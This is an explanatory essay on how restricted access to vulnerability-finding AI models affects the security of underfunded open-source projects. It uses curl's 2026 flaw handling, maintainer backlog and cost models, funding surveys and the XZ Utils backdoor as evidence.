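# Restricted cyber AI and the security of underfunded open-source software

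## How open-source flaws are found and fixed, and what restricted cyber AI is

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, change and reuse, usually free of charge. Much of it consists of libraries, which are ready-made components that other programs use for routine jobs such as encrypting a connection or unpacking a file. For a company, using a free library that has worked for twenty years is usually more sensible than writing its own. The common licences don't oblige the company to pay, help with repairs, or even tell the project that it uses the code. So a product built by thousands of engineers can depend on code looked after by a handful of maintainers, who review proposed changes and publish releases, often without pay.

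curl, a program for moving data over the internet, is a case in point. Daniel Stenberg, in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, the collected entries of its lead developer's blog, estimates that its library, libcurl, runs in thirty billion installations, among them cars, televisions, medical devices and phone apps. The number is rough, since most users of libcurl never tell the project about it. Apple has shipped curl with macOS for twenty-five years, as Stenberg (2026), in *Daniel's week, September 25, 2026*, noted on the anniversary. Yet curl belongs to no company or foundation and is not a legal entity of any kind.

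Suppose a shop runs its website on a server with Debian, a free operating system. The site's code is in PHP, a programming language. When a customer pays, PHP contacts the payment company through libcurl, the curl project's library, which is PHP's default engine for internet transfers. libcurl relies on nghttp2, a separate open-source library, to handle HTTP/2, a newer version of the web's main protocol. The shop's owner may have chosen Debian and PHP but has probably never heard of curl or nghttp2. curl is called upstream, and PHP, Debian and the shop are downstream of it. A flaw in curl can reach the shop along this chain, and the fix has to follow the same path. The curl project publishes it, Debian packages it, and the shop installs it.

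curl has suppliers of its own to worry about. The maintainers of Mbed TLS, one of the encryption libraries that curl supports, have announced that they will stop work on it in April 2027. If no new team appears, curl may have to drop it, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Daniel's week, October 16, 2026*.

### One flaw from discovery to installation

On 14 October 2026, the curl project released version 8.23.0, which fixed CVE-2026-92392, curl's first high-severity flaw since October 2023. Every release since February 2025 had contained the faulty code, according to The Hacker News' *curl Patches HTTP/2 Upload Flaw After PoC Demonstrates Client-Side Code Execution* (2026).

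Luna Tong of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, found the flaw using OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for searching open-source code for security problems. Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, explains the flaw as a use-after-free, in which a program releases the memory that held a record but mistakenly keeps a pointer to the old address. The program will then treat whatever is later stored at that address as the old record.

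In curl, the record belonged to a file upload. A hostile server could stall the upload, send part of a response and then reset the transfer while leaving the connection open. curl discarded the transfer but kept a pointer to its record. During the final clean-up, curl sent a stray request that leaked details of the client's memory layout, then wrote the server's reply into the memory the record had occupied. The reply overwrote the address of a function for curl to run, so curl ran the server's code instead.

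Tong also supplied a script for the malicious server and a Docker container so that the maintainers could watch the takeover happen. A Docker container is a packaged environment that behaves the same on any machine. The report reached curl on 15 September through HackerOne, a website for security reports, where only the reporter and curl's security team could read it. This is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainer about a flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or a deadline.

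The team confirmed the flaw within hours. Triage means deciding whether a report is real, whether it affects security and how urgent it is, and the urgency was harder to judge. The flaw could let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, which is about the worst thing a flaw can allow. But the victim would have to upload a file of roughly 135 kilobytes to a server that the attacker controls and that has a valid certificate. The attacker would also have to know the victim's exact build of curl and how its memory is arranged, which differs between Linux distributions, and would have only about 23 bytes to work with. A real attempt would most likely end in a crash. The team therefore rated the flaw HIGH, the second-highest of curl's four levels.

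In curl, the person who reports a flaw and the maintainers normally fix it together. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how they agree on what triggers the bug and work out a first patch, partly to make sure that they have understood it. The maintainers then review and rework the patch and turn the reporter's demonstration into a permanent test, a step that Stenberg explains in a guide for people who report flaws, in the *Tag Archives* of his blog. Beyond individual fixes, curl's developers have spent several years replacing internal pointers with identifiers that the program looks up each time it needs them. This slows the program slightly, but a leftover identifier is much less dangerous than a leftover pointer.

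The maintainers shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six, but no further, because they feared making new mistakes in a rush. The flaw was under embargo, the period in which people who know of a vulnerability keep it secret, until release day. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that customers who pay for curl support and a mailing list for Linux distributors would get the details and the fix early. The patch latency, the time from report to release, was 29 days.

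Stenberg put together the release, which fixed 24 vulnerabilities, and then applied the fixes to three older versions of curl, which took 55 patches. The same day, the project published the CVE record, a public entry with a number that everyone can use to refer to the vulnerability. curl is one of the organisations allowed to issue these numbers for their own software. The maintainers also have to write an advisory for each record, explaining what the flaw does, how an attacker triggers it and which versions have it.

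Users still had to install the update, which nobody upstream controls. The French government's computer emergency team, CERT-FR, published a notice within the day, *Multiples vulnérabilités dans Curl* (2026). Debian prepared a corrected package for version 13 of its system; version 12 had a curl too old to contain the flaw. Anyone unable to update could switch off HTTP/2. The full report, including an attack script, also became public on 14 October, which gave attackers an example to follow against users who had not updated. The Hacker News found no reports of actual attacks. Updates can be very slow to arrive, though. *SoK*, a survey of AI vulnerability research by Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), cites earlier work showing that in companies, more than half a year may pass before nine in ten machines have a fix for client software.

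Different people bore the cost of these stages.

| Stage | Who did the work | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery, proof, private report | Luna Tong at Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Triage | curl's security team | Nobody directly: membership of the team is unpaid |
| Fix and review | curl's maintainers, with the reporter | The maintainers, in time; sponsors, donors and support customers fund Stenberg's work |
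| Release and CVE record | Stenberg and the team | As for the fix |
| Fixes for older versions | Stenberg | Customers with support contracts |
| Packaging and installation | Debian and other distributors, then whoever runs the machine | The distributors and operators |

curl's security team had six members in October 2026 (Stenberg, 2026, *The 2026 curl team*), and they also make the project's main decisions. This is a comfortable position for an open-source project, and curl also has a lead developer who works on it full time and customers who pay for support. Stenberg thinks too many projects depend on a single maintainer to survive. In those projects, one person has to do every step in the table between the report and the release.

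### Bugs, candidates, vulnerabilities and exploits

A bug is any mistake in a program. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use to break the program's security. A suspected vulnerability is called a candidate. It becomes a confirmed vulnerability once the maintainer or another competent party has examined it and agreed that it is real. A working exploit, which is an attack that succeeds, is the strongest proof of a vulnerability. An input that reliably crashes the program is weaker proof, but it may be enough to show the flaw and may give an attacker nothing beyond the crash.

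These distinctions mattered in November 2026, when Anthropic sent curl the results of an OSS Scanner run under a subject line announcing 45 security vulnerabilities. A curl maintainer had signed the project up for the service a few days before. In the terms just given, these were 45 candidates. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026), the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all at the lowest severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs at all, and one came with a suggested patch that would have created the vulnerability it was supposed to remove. About nine in ten of the candidates pointed to a real mistake, and about one in nine to a vulnerability.

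The curl project partly decides for itself which flaws count as vulnerabilities. It has been raising its bar for the lowest severity because many AI-written reports describe combinations of options that no real application is likely to use. Each issue reported as a vulnerability has to be assessed, and each confirmed one needs a CVE record, an advisory and patches for older versions. In September 2026 the security company Aisle sent curl 160 issues that it explicitly said were *not* vulnerabilities, and the maintainers have been going through them in whatever order they like, with no deadline.

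Anthropic's own figures are very different from curl's. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reported results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected organisations. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 candidates from open-source projects that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% of them valid and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical. These results are compatible with the one in nine at curl because the samples differed. The firms checked the highest-rated findings from a scan of more than a thousand projects, while curl's team checked a batch that Anthropic had rated almost entirely as low, from a single program with a long history of security testing. The judges differed too, and a maintainer has reason to be stricter because they must deal with the consequences of the label. Neither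 percentage alone is a good guide to what share of the reports a maintainer receives are security problems.

Some confirmed vulnerabilities now skip the private stages described above. Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked reporters to post low- and medium-severity flaws in its public issue tracker, and has kept only high and critical reports secret. More than 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) calls the change a survival strategy for an overloaded team and concedes that it gives attackers slightly more time to exploit flaws.

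### Restricted cyber AI

Restricted cyber AI is a model, or a setting of a model, that can find or exploit vulnerabilities and that its developer offers only to approved users. For example, a company can sell a model to everyone but lift some of its safeguards only for security professionals it has vetted. Open-weight models, by contrast, have trained parameters that anyone can download and run. Developers have reason to be cautious because finding a flaw and proving it take the same skills whether the user means to repair the program or break into it; only patching is mainly defensive.

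The current arrangements began in April 2026, when Anthropic declined to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public and gave it to selected partners under the name Project Glasswing. By 22 May there were about 50 partners, mostly organisations that build or maintain widely used software. Together with Anthropic, they had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Anthropic said that no company, itself included, yet had safeguards strong enough to stop serious misuse of such a model. Its separate scan of open-source projects had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities of all severities by the same date. The blog post *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) stresses that Mythos found only one in curl.

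OpenAI followed on 22 June with *Patch the Planet* (2026), part of a wider cyber-defence effort called Daybreak. Engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits used a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, on 19 open-source projects. They checked every finding by hand before it went to a maintainer, and also wrote patches. curl was among the first projects to join.

By September Anthropic was also running OSS Scanner, the service that found the curl flaw described above. Anthropic scans the code on its own machines and sends maintainers the results, rather than giving them access to the model. Stenberg does not believe the company has said which model it uses. A small project can therefore benefit from a strong model's findings, and take on the work they create, without being able to run the model itself.

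AI agents can find, prove and patch real vulnerabilities without human help, and could do so before any of these programmes existed. Lbath and colleagues rated AI systems by how much of each task was left for a human to do, and counted a result only where most of the system's output held up. Work counted as unaided even if a person checked the output afterwards, as long as nobody stepped in during the task. Agents were finding and proving vulnerabilities unaided by the middle of 2025, and patching them by October. By then, Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, and maintainers of the Linux kernel and of Netty, a networking library, had merged fixes that other agents wrote.

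Mythos Preview added the ability to find flaws, as accurately as an expert, in code that specialists and automated tests had already checked for years. Less capable systems that anyone can sign up for also do well. A security firm confirmed 96% of the findings of one commercial agent, Aikido Attack.

There is less evidence that AI agents can patch flaws than that they can find them, because few reports count how many of an agent's patches hold up. The best figure comes from OpenAI's Defense Factory, a production system for partners, where engineers withdrew only 0.53% of the fixes. At curl, some of the patches that came with the 45 candidates were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still unfixed on 18 November.

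### The argument against restriction

Critics of restriction can build a case on these facts that small open-source projects come out worse. It has four premises:

1. Access to restricted cyber AI goes mainly to organisations that already have money and security staff.
2. Reports of vulnerabilities reach small open-source projects faster than those projects can fix them.
3. Reported vulnerabilities that stay unfixed raise the risk to the people who use the software.
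4. A different access policy would do better.

Each of these claims could be true while another is false. Access might go mostly to rich organisations without harming small projects, if those organisations search the small projects' code and help with repairs. For example, curl's worst flaw in three years was discovered by an Anthropic employee. Maintainers might be overwhelmed mainly by reports from public models, in which case changing who may use the restricted ones would do little for them. Whether an unfixed report endangers users depends on what attackers know and do, which can't be determined from a count of open reports. The policy claim is the most demanding because it is a comparison. Wider access could help both maintainers and attackers, so anyone who proposes it has to explain who should get the models and why a project with one unpaid maintainer would be safer as a result.

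## What it would mean for the security gap to widen

The complaint that small projects come out worse could mean that their users are in more danger than they used to be, or only that they are in more danger than the users of well-funded software. The security gap refers to the second meaning, the difference in exposure to attack between underfunded and well-funded software.

A project's exposure is the harm its users can expect from flaws in its code over some period, such as a year. It depends on how many flaws attackers can find, how long they can use each one, how many machines run the faulty version and what an attack can do there. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026), a mathematical model of company networks, defines the exposure window as the time defenders need for a repair minus the time attackers need for a reliable exploit, or zero if the repair comes first. If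 a repair takes 30 days and an exploit takes 20, the window is ten days. If AI halves the attackers' time, the window doubles to 20 days, even though the maintainer is no slower. Faghani measures both times from when somebody discovers the flaw, but a project's overall exposure also includes flaws that only attackers know about.

A flaw counts towards the exposure of the project whose code contains it. In the web shop described earlier, a flaw in nghttp2 adds to nghttp2's exposure even if the victim is a customer of a rich company. Large companies have one reason to care about the gap because such flaws can harm their customers.

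Nobody can measure exposure directly, so people tend to use something easier to count, such as disclosures, unfixed reports or staff. For example, *Cyber risk in 2026* (Moschetta and Winslow, 2026) describes a World Economic Forum survey in which 46% of small organisations said they lacked cyber expertise, against 29% of large ones. This gap in skills may well cause a gap in exposure, but it could also stay the same while the gap in exposure grew or shrank.

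### The gap and total exposure

The security gap can widen even when both large and small projects become safer. In an invented example, the group of large projects and the group of small ones each have 100 units of exposure before AI. Afterwards, the large projects have 20 and the small ones have 80. Total exposure has halved, from 200 to 100, but the gap has grown from zero to 60.

The gap can also shrink while everyone becomes worse off. If attackers get a powerful tool first, large projects might go from 20 to 90 and small ones from 80 to 100, shrinking the gap from 60 to 10. So a wider gap is not necessarily bad for small projects, and closing it is a poor goal if that means making large projects less safe.

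The gap can also be measured as a difference or a ratio, and one can shrink while the other grows. If the exposure of large projects falls from 50 units to 10 and that of small projects falls from 100 to 40, the difference shrinks from 50 to 30, but the ratio rises from two to four. Here the gap means the difference, because that is how much safer the users of small projects would be if their software were as secure as large projects. The ratio may matter more to an attacker choosing a target. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that many badly defended companies have escaped attack mainly because skilled attackers are scarce and go where the returns are best. If large projects become much harder to attack, some attackers may turn to small ones, which would raise the exposure of small projects above 40.

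### The balance between attackers and defenders

People also confuse the gap with the offense-defense balance, which is whether attackers or defenders gain more from extra effort. Murphy and Stone summarise the standard account, a 2019 analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe. In that account, more investment helps attackers when both sides invest little, because defenders are unlikely to have found the flaws that attackers find. Once both invest a lot, further investment helps defenders, because a program that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws and defenders can eventually find nearly all of them.

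A toy calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *q*, and defenders fix everything they find. Attackers are left with a share *q*(1 − *q*) of the flaws, which is 9% when *q* is 0.1, 25% when it is 0.5 and 9% again when it is 0.9. The same AI can therefore help attackers in a neglected program, where it raises *q* from 0.1 to 0.5, and defenders in a well-tested one, where it raises *q* from 0.5 to 0.9.

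The calculation assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. Murphy and Stone think the usual debate is wrong to assume this of what they call trailing-edge organisations, companies that run old software and invest little in security. They are writing about companies, but a maintainer with a few spare hours has much the same problem. If defenders fix only a fraction *f* of the flaws they find, attackers are left with a share *q*(1 − *fq*) of all flaws. When *q* is 0.9, that share is 74% if defenders fix one in five of the flaws they find, compared with 9% if they fix them all. If defenders fix less than half of what they find, any equal improvement in both sides' tools leaves attackers with more flaws.

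Restriction changes the result because it keeps attackers from getting the same tool as defenders. If attackers' chance of finding a given flaw stays at 0.1 while friendly scanners' chance rises to 0.9, and maintainers still fix only one in five of the flaws the scanners find, the share of flaws that attackers find and maintainers haven't fixed drops slightly, from 9.8% to 8.2%. This is the best case for restriction, and it depends on attackers staying at 0.1.

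### Compared with what?

Whether the gap has widened depends on what the present is compared with. The claim that AI has widened the gap compares today's restricted access with a world without cyber AI. The claim that restriction has widened it compares restricted access with open release, in which anyone could use the models. A proposal to give small projects access has to improve on the current restricted arrangements. The table continues with the invented numbers and adds two guesses about open release.

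| World | Exposure of large projects | Exposure of small projects | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such AI | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Restricted access | 20 | 80 | 60 | 100 |
| Open release that helps attackers more | 50 | 90 | 40 | 140 |
| Open release that helps defenders more | 15 | 40 | 25 | 55 |

Restriction widens the gap compared with either version of open release. But if open release mostly helps attackers, small projects are still safer under restriction, at 80 instead of 90, so the wider gap alone does not prove that restriction is the wrong policy.

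Which version of open release is more realistic depends on who lacks a good model today. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) points out that withholding a model delays only people who can't get a comparable one elsewhere, for instance by theft or from a foreign developer. In Commey's illustrative figures, well-equipped attackers find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70. The chance of still having none after *t* years is e^(−rate × *t*), or 39% for the attackers and 50% for the defenders after one year. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it at that point helps the defenders more. Opportunistic attackers have few substitutes, though, so they get nearly the full benefit of a release. Commey finds that permanent restriction, a head start for defenders or immediate release can each be best, depending on the assumptions, and that release can narrow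 the gap in capability while raising total risk.

The best data so far fit none of the three comparisons exactly. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 members of Project Glasswing with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from using its models. After the members got access to Mythos Preview, their vulnerability disclosures rose by about 120% relative to those of the Chinese firms. Relative to 26 large firms outside China, the rise was only about 40%, although that comparison stops in May 2026 and the members' disclosures kept climbing afterwards. All these firms could use other AI tools, so the study measured the advantage of Mythos over weaker models, and the effect of having AI tools at all could be larger. The study also has no comparison with a case in which Mythos was open to everyone.

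Disclosure counts also don't measure exposure to attack. The number of members' flaws that attackers exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month, though the estimate is too imprecise to exclude a moderate change. The study covers mostly big companies, so any effect on small projects would be indirect. One possible route is through outside researchers. Mosk found that those who had worked only on Glasswing members' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other vendors outside China. If some of that effort reaches small projects, it could narrow the gap, or it could give maintainers more reports than they can handle.

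### When a backlog grows

Whether maintainers can keep up depends partly on how much work the reports create. Suppose a project gets *r* reports a week, and each takes *h* hours to triage. If a share *p* of the reports are valid and need a fix, and each fix takes *g* hours, the weekly work is *r*(*h* + *pg*) hours. The backlog grows if that exceeds the hours available.

The table shows this with illustrative numbers for a maintainer with five hours a week who receives three reports. A bare report describes a suspected flaw and leaves the maintainer to confirm and fix it, while a complete one includes a test that triggers the flaw and a usable patch.

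| Type of report | *h* | *g* | *p* | Hours needed for 3 reports | Reports that 5 hours can cover | Valid reports fixed per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare, mostly wrong | 3 | 5 | 0.2 | 12 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Bare, mostly right | 3 | 5 | 0.9 | 22.5 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| Complete, mostly wrong | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Complete, mostly right | 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 8.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

More accurate reports can mean more work for the maintainer, because a false report needs only triage while a valid one also needs a fix. When the share of valid bare reports rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the maintainer can handle only 0.67 a week, down from 1.25. Better packaging helps a lot, but even complete reports take more than the five hours available if nearly all of them are right.

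Accuracy still helps, because with accurate bare reports the maintainer fixes more than twice as many real problems in the same five hours. But 2.7 real problems are now reported each week, and 2.1 of them stay unfixed. These problems were already in the code, but now somebody knows about them.

When reports are bare and mostly wrong, the queue grows by 1.75 reports a week, or 91 in a year. If the maintainer takes reports in order, one that arrives at the end of that year waits about 73 weeks. Taking the most dangerous first would be better, but the maintainer has to do some triage to identify them.

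The invented numbers are realistic. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated that popular projects used to get two or three reports a week and less popular ones about one a month, and spoke of two to eight hours of a maintainer's time. If a project gets one bare, mostly wrong report a month, a maintainer with five hours a week could handle about five times that many. But Robinson also said that some projects now get hundreds of reports at once. A batch of 100 bare, mostly wrong reports would take the same maintainer 80 weeks, even if nothing else came in.

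curl has been through something similar with far more hours to spend. In one April week it received seven security reports and confirmed one, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Daniel's week, April 11, 2026*. At three hours to triage and five to fix, that would be 26 hours of work, before counting the ordinary bugs among the other six. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that junk reports had practically stopped, and that about 15 to 16% of submissions were now real vulnerabilities, with many more of the rest pointing to some genuine mistake. So the value of *p* depends on whether one counts vulnerabilities or everything that needs fixing, and *g* is larger for a vulnerability because of the advisory and the CVE record. By May, in *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg was spending nearly every day on the queue, and warned that unless the team handled reports about as fast as they came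 in, "the backlog just grows".

Faghani's model rests on the same condition and adds two complications. Overload makes triage worse, so a dangerous flaw may wait behind trivial ones, and programmers keep adding new flaws. A powerful scanner first finds a large stock of old flaws, then a steady flow of new ones. If the old flaws are most of the problem, the backlog may be temporary. A commenter on Stenberg's April post from HAProxy, an open-source project that distributes network traffic among servers, predicted some weeks or months of extra releases and then fewer than before. That can happen only if a project is able to get through the old flaws. The condition applies to open source too, but the simulated results may not, because Faghani simulated company networks.

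### Who pays for a report

Each hour in *h* and *g* is work that the sender could have done instead. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, use the word "bugonomics" for the economics of finding, proving and fixing flaws. They divide the cost of a search into five parts and add them up:

*C*total = *C*G + *C*V + *C*I + *C*R + *C*T

| Cost | Work | Who does it for a bare report | Who does it for a complete report |
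|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, *C*G | Running the model and its tools to produce candidates | Sender | Sender |
| Validation, *C*V | Reproducing candidates and removing duplicates | Maintainer | Sender |
| Impact, *C*I | Showing what an attacker could do, where that affects priority | Maintainer | Usually the sender |
| Remediation packaging, *C*R | Writing the patch, the tests and an explanation | Maintainer | Sender |
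| Recipient's triage, *C*T | Setting priorities, reviewing the patch, disclosing and releasing | Maintainer | Maintainer |

Pesoli and colleagues use "triage" more broadly than usual, extending it as far as the release. They argue that the organisation doing the search should pay for generation, validation and remediation packaging before it contacts the project. Luna Tong's report to curl, which included an attack script and a ready-made test environment, covered much of this work. In the backlog model, a sender who validates the flaw lowers *h*, and one who also supplies a good patch lowers *g*.

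AI has made it cheap to produce vulnerability reports, which shifts the burden to the people who check them. Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on a thousand runs of Mythos Preview that produced several dozen findings. In an earlier search of the Firefox browser with a different Claude model, Anthropic sent 112 reports to Firefox's developer, Mozilla, which accepted 22 of them, or about one in five, as vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking the reports would cost between $5,600 and $56,000 if an expert charging $100 to $250 an hour spent between half an hour and two hours on each. The hours and wages are assumptions, but they show that checking the results can easily cost as much as producing them. Mozilla has paid staff to do this work, while volunteers do it unpaid in their evenings and weekends, at no cost to the sender.

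The formulas understate one part of that burden. Pesoli and colleagues count the recipient's triage time only for accepted findings, although they acknowledge in the text that a false report can also take up a maintainer's time. The backlog model counts *h* for every report, which is closer to what happens when a sender doesn't check reports before submitting them.

They suggest judging a search by the number of accepted fixes per maintainer-hour. By that measure, the bare, mostly wrong reports above score 0.05 and the complete, mostly right ones score 0.32. Improving accuracy alone raises the score only to 0.12. Outsiders can rarely calculate the score for a restricted model because they don't know how many hours recipients have spent on its findings.

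### Three hard cases

The number of unfixed reports can be a misleading measure of the security gap. A small library that nobody scans receives no reports, so its backlog is empty and it would rank among the safest projects by that measure. If attackers have no new tools, the library's exposure hasn't changed, and the gap widens only because large projects have become safer. If attackers get a capable model, the library's exposure rises while its backlog stays empty.

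Even if somebody scans the library, its maintainer may not be able to keep up with the reports. This is common with bulk reporting. Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers fixed only 5 to 26% of the reports, and that the share was no better before language models. If all flaws are equally dangerous and the maintainer fixes one in five, exposure falls from 100 to 80. A well-funded team that gets the same scan and fixes four in five reduces its exposure from 100 to 20. These are the same numbers as at the start of the section, even though both projects were scanned equally here. Giving the small project its own access to the model would change little unless the model also took over some of the checking and patching. The figure of 80 also depends on attackers learning nothing from the unfixed reports. If details leak, or the sender publishes them when a deadline runs out, exposure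 could rise above 100.

An abandoned project has zero hours available, so improving *h*, *g* or *p* makes no difference. Mbed TLS could become one if nobody replaces its departing maintainers. A scan can still reduce exposure, but only if someone else acts on the results, such as a Linux distribution that patches its own copy or a program like curl that drops the library. Because there is no maintainer to give a model to, the choice between restriction and open release affects only what attackers can find and whether outsiders willing to write a fix have the tools to do it.

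## How much time and money small projects have for security

Few maintainers have the five hours a week for security reports that the backlog example assumed. The main evidence comes from Tidelift, a company that used money from businesses to pay maintainers to look after their projects. It surveyed over 300 maintainers in 2023, according to Security Magazine. Help Net Security's *Unpaid open source maintainers struggle with increased security demands* reports that 60% of them called themselves unpaid hobbyists, 23% earned some of their income from maintaining and 13% earned most or all of it that way.

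Only 7% of the unpaid hobbyists spent more than 20 hours a week on their projects, compared with 27% of the partly paid maintainers and 81% of the professionals. About a fifth of all respondents spent that much time, and half of them were professionals, who made up only 13% of the sample.

Maintainers in Tidelift's surveys said they spent 4% of their time on security in 2021 and 11% in 2024. For someone who works on a project five hours a week, 11% is 33 minutes. At the rates in the backlog example, bare, mostly wrong reports take four hours each on average, so this person would need about seven weeks for each one. Robinson estimates that less popular projects used to get roughly one report a month, which would already have been more than this person could handle. In practice, a maintainer may do nothing about security for half a year and then spend several weekends on one report.

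### Who gets paid

Tidelift repeated the survey in mid-2024 with more than 400 respondents. The share of unpaid maintainers was still 60%, according to Tidelift's *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*. Lippert's *Many open source maintainers quit* reports that only about 12% could live on their open-source work.

The people in both samples chose to answer a company whose business was paying maintainers. Paid maintainers were probably more likely to hear about the surveys, so the unpaid share among all maintainers may be well above 60%. But the surveys count every maintainer equally, whether their library has a hundred users or runs on every phone. Companies are more likely to employ people who maintain widely used libraries, so the unpaid share among maintainers of the most widely used software could be below 60%.

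Even very popular software often depends on one or two people. *Census III of Free and Open Source Software*, a 2024 study by researchers from Harvard and the Linux Foundation, ranks packages by how often security-scanning firms found them in their customers' products. It also reports who wrote the changes to about fifty of the top projects. A single developer made more than 80% of a year's changes in roughly one in six of these projects, and one or two developers did in about four in ten.

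This count leaves out npm, the main collection of JavaScript packages, where one-person packages are common, so it probably understates the problem. It also covers only software used by companies that pay for scanning. Counting changes is an imperfect way to count maintainers because it misses people who mainly review others' work, and a very productive developer may have colleagues who could take over. A project with one main developer is also not necessarily short of money, since that developer may work on it full time, as Stenberg does on curl.

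Money is just as uneven among the foundations that support open-source projects. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in 2024 the Linux Foundation took in $292 million, while the Apache Software Foundation, which relies on volunteers and sponsors, took in $2.4 million. Apache hosts roughly 300 projects, so its income comes to about $8,000 per project. It spends the money on shared services such as servers and legal help and doesn't pay people to write code. But employers pay many Apache developers to work on its projects, so a foundation's income is a poor measure of how many hours people spend on its projects.

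Companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist, according to a Harvard Business School estimate that Zorz mentions. But they get the same libraries whether or not they contribute, which economists call the free-rider problem.

It is harder to tell whether pay improves security. In Tidelift's survey, paid maintainers were 55% more likely than unpaid ones to follow important security and maintenance practices, according to Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security*. This is a relative figure, so if 20% of unpaid maintainers followed a practice, 31% of paid ones would. Some difference is to be expected, because Tidelift paid maintainers partly to adopt such practices. Companies may also prefer to fund projects that are already well run. Tidelift had a commercial interest in the result as well. And even maintainers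 who follow good practices do not necessarily fix flaws quickly.

### Exhaustion and the XZ Utils backdoor

Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* reports that 22% of the maintainers Tidelift surveyed had quit at least one of their projects and another 36% had considered it. The most common reasons were other demands of life and work (54%), loss of interest (51%) and burnout (44%), while 38% said they weren't paid enough to make it worthwhile, up from 32% in the previous survey.

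The fifth of maintainers in these figures may include people who dropped one package but still maintain others. However, people who have left open source altogether rarely answer surveys of maintainers, so the true number of departures could be higher. Money would help with only some of the reasons people leave. It can free up a maintainer's evenings, but it may not do much for someone who has lost interest in a library after fifteen years.

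XZ Utils is such a library, and it shows how a maintainer's exhaustion can become a security problem. Nearly every Linux system includes it, yet Lasse Collin had maintained it alone and without pay for many years. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches. The following spring, other previously unknown accounts complained on the project's mailing list that Collin worked too slowly and urged him to hand over to somebody with more time. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems, that XZ was an unpaid hobby, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role.

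By March 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases. One from February 2024 contained a backdoor, a hidden way into a system. Most of it was concealed in files that looked like test data, and a script found only in the release package added it when a distributor built the library. On several Linux distributions, the program that handles remote logins loads this library indirectly. Anyone with the backdoor's secret key could have run commands on those machines without a password.

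Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 because remote logins on a test machine were taking half a second longer than they should. By then it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora but hardly any systems in ordinary use. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. Many investigators suspect a government was behind the operation and think the complaining accounts were part of it.

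The attacker could get in without a flaw in Collin's code because Collin was tired and made every decision alone, and nobody else was paying enough attention to notice a bad one. Overworked maintainers are usually told to find a second maintainer. Collin did, but a project with no money can rarely check who a volunteer is. A salary for Collin or a paid reviewer would have made the pressure less effective, but a patient attacker can also get a job at a company.

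### Large projects report the most junk

Some pressures on maintainers may be greater at large projects than at small ones. In October 2026, a Linux Foundation survey asked 234 open-source contributors and maintainers about generative AI. The maintainers estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests (proposed code changes) were low-quality "AI slop", and the estimate was 31% on projects with more than 50 contributors (*New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*). Among maintainers of these large projects, 69% also reported an increase in contributions, compared with 59% of all maintainers.

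On the large projects, burnout had replaced code quality as the maintainers' main worry, and 64% of maintainers said AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer. Maintainers of Godot, a free game engine with far more than 50 contributors, also complained of exhaustion and low morale after a surge of AI-written submissions, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Code Overwhelms Open Source Maintainers, Causing Burnout* (2026). Carter points out in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* that people who work alone or in small teams often save time with AI.

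So small projects probably don't get the largest share of junk, but they could still have the most per maintainer, which the survey didn't measure. In an invented example, a large project gets 200 pull requests a month, 31% of them poor, and has ten reviewers, so each has about six poor ones to reject. A one-person project gets 40, of which 20% are poor, so its maintainer has eight. With a few changes to these numbers, each reviewer at the large project would have more to reject than the lone maintainer.

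A project with fifty contributors also usually has far fewer people who can approve changes, and some of the fifty may have only fixed a typo. A project can therefore count as large in this survey and still be short of both money and reviewers, as Godot seems to be. Large projects are better known, so people who want an impressive name on a CV have more reason to send them patches.

The percentages have several limitations. They are the maintainers' own guesses, and the line between a poor contribution and one written with AI is not always clear. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, describes the 31% as low-quality *or* AI-generated, so it could include good work written with AI. The survey had 234 respondents, so the group from large projects must be small. The foundation probably reached mostly people who already follow its work, and Red Hat,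 a company that sells open-source software, sponsored the survey. Pull requests also differ from vulnerability reports, because a maintainer can leave a poor pull request open for a year without endangering anyone but has to read a security report to know whether it is safe to ignore.

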